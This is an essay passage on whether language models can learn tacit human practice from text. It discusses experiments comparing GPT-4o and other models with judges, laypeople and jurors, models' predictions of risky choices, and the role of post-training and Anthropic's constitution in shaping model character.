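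In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o. Like the students, it relied strongly on the precedent, and sympathy for the defendant didn't affect its decisions. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to take sympathy into account, but it still followed the precedent. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

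The evidence about the judges is weaker than the evidence about the model. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Judges may therefore be less predictable than either account suggests, though a war crimes trial may arouse stronger feelings than a car accident.

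### Did the model learn the official account?

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner attributed the model's behaviour to its training data. He argued that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out the real motives. In Oakeshott's terms, that story is an abridgment of judicial practice. The 2016 experiment supports Posner's claim about the opinions, since anyone who read only the judges' reasons would have concluded that they were formalists.

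Whether it could have learned the practice from text depends on which text it had. Suppose that, on the same law and evidence, judges uphold 80% of convictions of arrogant defendants and 40% of convictions of remorseful ones, but no judge writes this down. A learner can still discover the pattern from the lawyers' briefs and the outcomes, because the briefs describe the defendants. It may miss the pattern if it has only the judges' opinions, because a judge writes the opinion after deciding and chooses which facts to include. As with the support agents' chats, the record has to contain what the expert was responding to.

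However, the corpus contains much writing about judging besides judicial opinions. Legal realists have argued for a century that judges respond to more than rules. Lawyers write memoirs, journalists report on lenient and harsh courts, and the 2016 experiment was published long before GPT-4o existed. A model that only repeated what people have written about judges would have had plenty to base a prediction on that sympathy affects their decisions.

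Post-training could also explain the formalism. Developers train their models to follow instructions and to avoid treating people differently for irrelevant reasons, so a model playing a judge may apply the rule it is given, regardless of what it learned about judges in pretraining. The results in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) fit this explanation. Six experiments with about 50,000 decisions compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. A model seems unlikely to have learned such a sharp division from court opinions, which are full of attempts to reconcile law and justice.

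But the models were only somewhat less formalist when asked to predict judges' decisions instead of deciding the cases themselves. If they had a good picture of how judges behave and were simply not acting on it, this change should have made more difference. Both causes probably contribute. The summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, attributes the formalism to GPT-4o's architecture, but an experiment with prompts can't show that. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be more informative. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't released the pretrained version.

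Models are less detached in other roles. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes a test in which models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and heard emotional statements from defendants. The models tended to keep their early impressions, and their decisions varied with ideology and with affinity for the defendant. This shows that the models' decisions can depend on more than the law. It doesn't show that models judge as real jurors do, because the test left out discussion among jurors and a model may have been acting out a stereotype of the person it was playing.

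### How ordinary people judge carelessness

Laypeople depart from legal textbooks too, and here some models followed the people. American law students learn to think about negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss the accident would cause. If a $100 railing would prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected loss is $200, so the owner should have bought the railing. Whether other owners have railings is at most indirectly relevant.

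Christopher Jaeger found in 2021 that ordinary people blamed someone much more for skipping a precaution when most people take it, while the cost of the precaution made no significant difference. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with twelve language models, each playing 117 invented Americans. Each simulated person answered in a separate session to prevent the model from adjusting its answers to fit the purpose of the experiment.

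Most of the models also assigned more blame when the precaution was common, and its cost had little effect on their ratings, but they responded less strongly than people did to how common it was. Ordinary people's ratings rose by about 5 points on a 21-point scale, while those of the closest model rose by 2.6. When the models weren't given an invented person to play, the closest model's ratings rose by 4.6, though on average the invented people improved the match with human ratings. Jaeger's article was public before most of these models existed, so their training data may have included his findings. But the data also included a great deal of law and economics, and the models' ratings didn't follow the formula.

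Arbel's other two experiments were less successful. One concerned a hidden $2.99 fee, which laypeople are more inclined than lawyers to think a court would enforce. Most models answered that question within the laypeople's range, but on whether the customer had consented, about as many models resembled lawyers as laypeople. The other experiment concerned a shop assistant's lies. People think a customer has consented more when the lie is about reward points than when it is about what the product is, even if the points matter more to the customer. Six of the nine models gave the opposite answer. Arbel highlights the models that matched people, but with so many models tested, one would expect a few to match by chance.

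Perhaps the negligence result was easier to get from text because people constantly argue in writing about blame, while federal judges rarely discuss in public how a defendant made them feel. When someone posts about a neighbour's unfenced pool, people reply that everyone else on the street has a fence. These replies are themselves lay judgements, so the corpus contains the practice directly.

### How rational models expect people to be

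People's stated reasoning also differs from their actual choices about money and risk. Given a choice between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, many people take the $40, although the toss is worth $50 on average. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict what people had chosen in thousands of such gambles. The models' predictions matched the option with the higher average value more closely than people's real choices did.

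The team also tested the reverse task, asking models to infer what someone wants from what they chose. Here the models' inferences closely matched people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models had learned people's expectations of each other's behaviour better than the behaviour itself. This makes sense for models trained on written explanations, since anyone who explains a choice in writing has a reason to make it look sensible, and Nisbett and Wilson found that such explanations often miss the real cause.

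Written records of choices can correct this. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a Llama model further on transcripts of psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The result, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every case better than psychologists' own models. The transcripts are plain text, but few people outside a laboratory would write anything like them. The general-purpose models that Ryan Liu and colleagues tested are now old, and larger ones with more varied training may represent people more realistically.

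### Whether a moral compass needs an upbringing

Collins and Thorne hold that people build a moral compass in ways that aren't open to language models, which is a stronger claim than that models lack some information about norms. On questions such as Covid lockdowns, they say, experts' judgements depend on moral codes and social understanding, which a model has only as "whatever is found in the haphazard content of the written corpus". This follows from Collins's general view that collective tacit knowledge comes from growing up in a society.

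The claim is too pessimistic about knowledge of norms in societies that write a lot. Models learned enough from the corpus's haphazard content to predict American opinion better than most Americans' own ratings did. The claim is more convincing for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which the models were far less able to tell apart.

But a moral compass involves caring as well as knowing what others approve of. A child who breaks a friend's toy sees the friend cry, may lose the friendship, and learns both to predict such things and to care about them. Oakeshott described moral habit as a habit of affection as well as behaviour. A corpus contains many descriptions of shame and remorse, so a model can learn when people feel them without having anything to lose itself. It might predict exactly which remark would hurt and still have no settled tendency to avoid it. Pretraining rewards predicting what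 cruel people write as much as what kind people write, so any such tendency has to come largely from what developers do afterwards.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, puts more weight on ethical practice than on ethical theorising and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Oakeshott would have liked this aim, but he might have pointed out that a constitution is itself a statement of ideals. He once observed that a theory of jokes is not itself a joke, and the same distinction applies to a document that praises practical wisdom.

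Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce example conversations and to rank possible replies, and trains Claude on the results. This is closer to Ryle's mixture of precepts, examples and criticism than to learning rules by heart. Unlike in a child's upbringing, much of the correction comes from a written text rather than from people the learner has pleased or hurt. If a model trained this way is tactful, its tact may come as much from those corrections as from the corpus.
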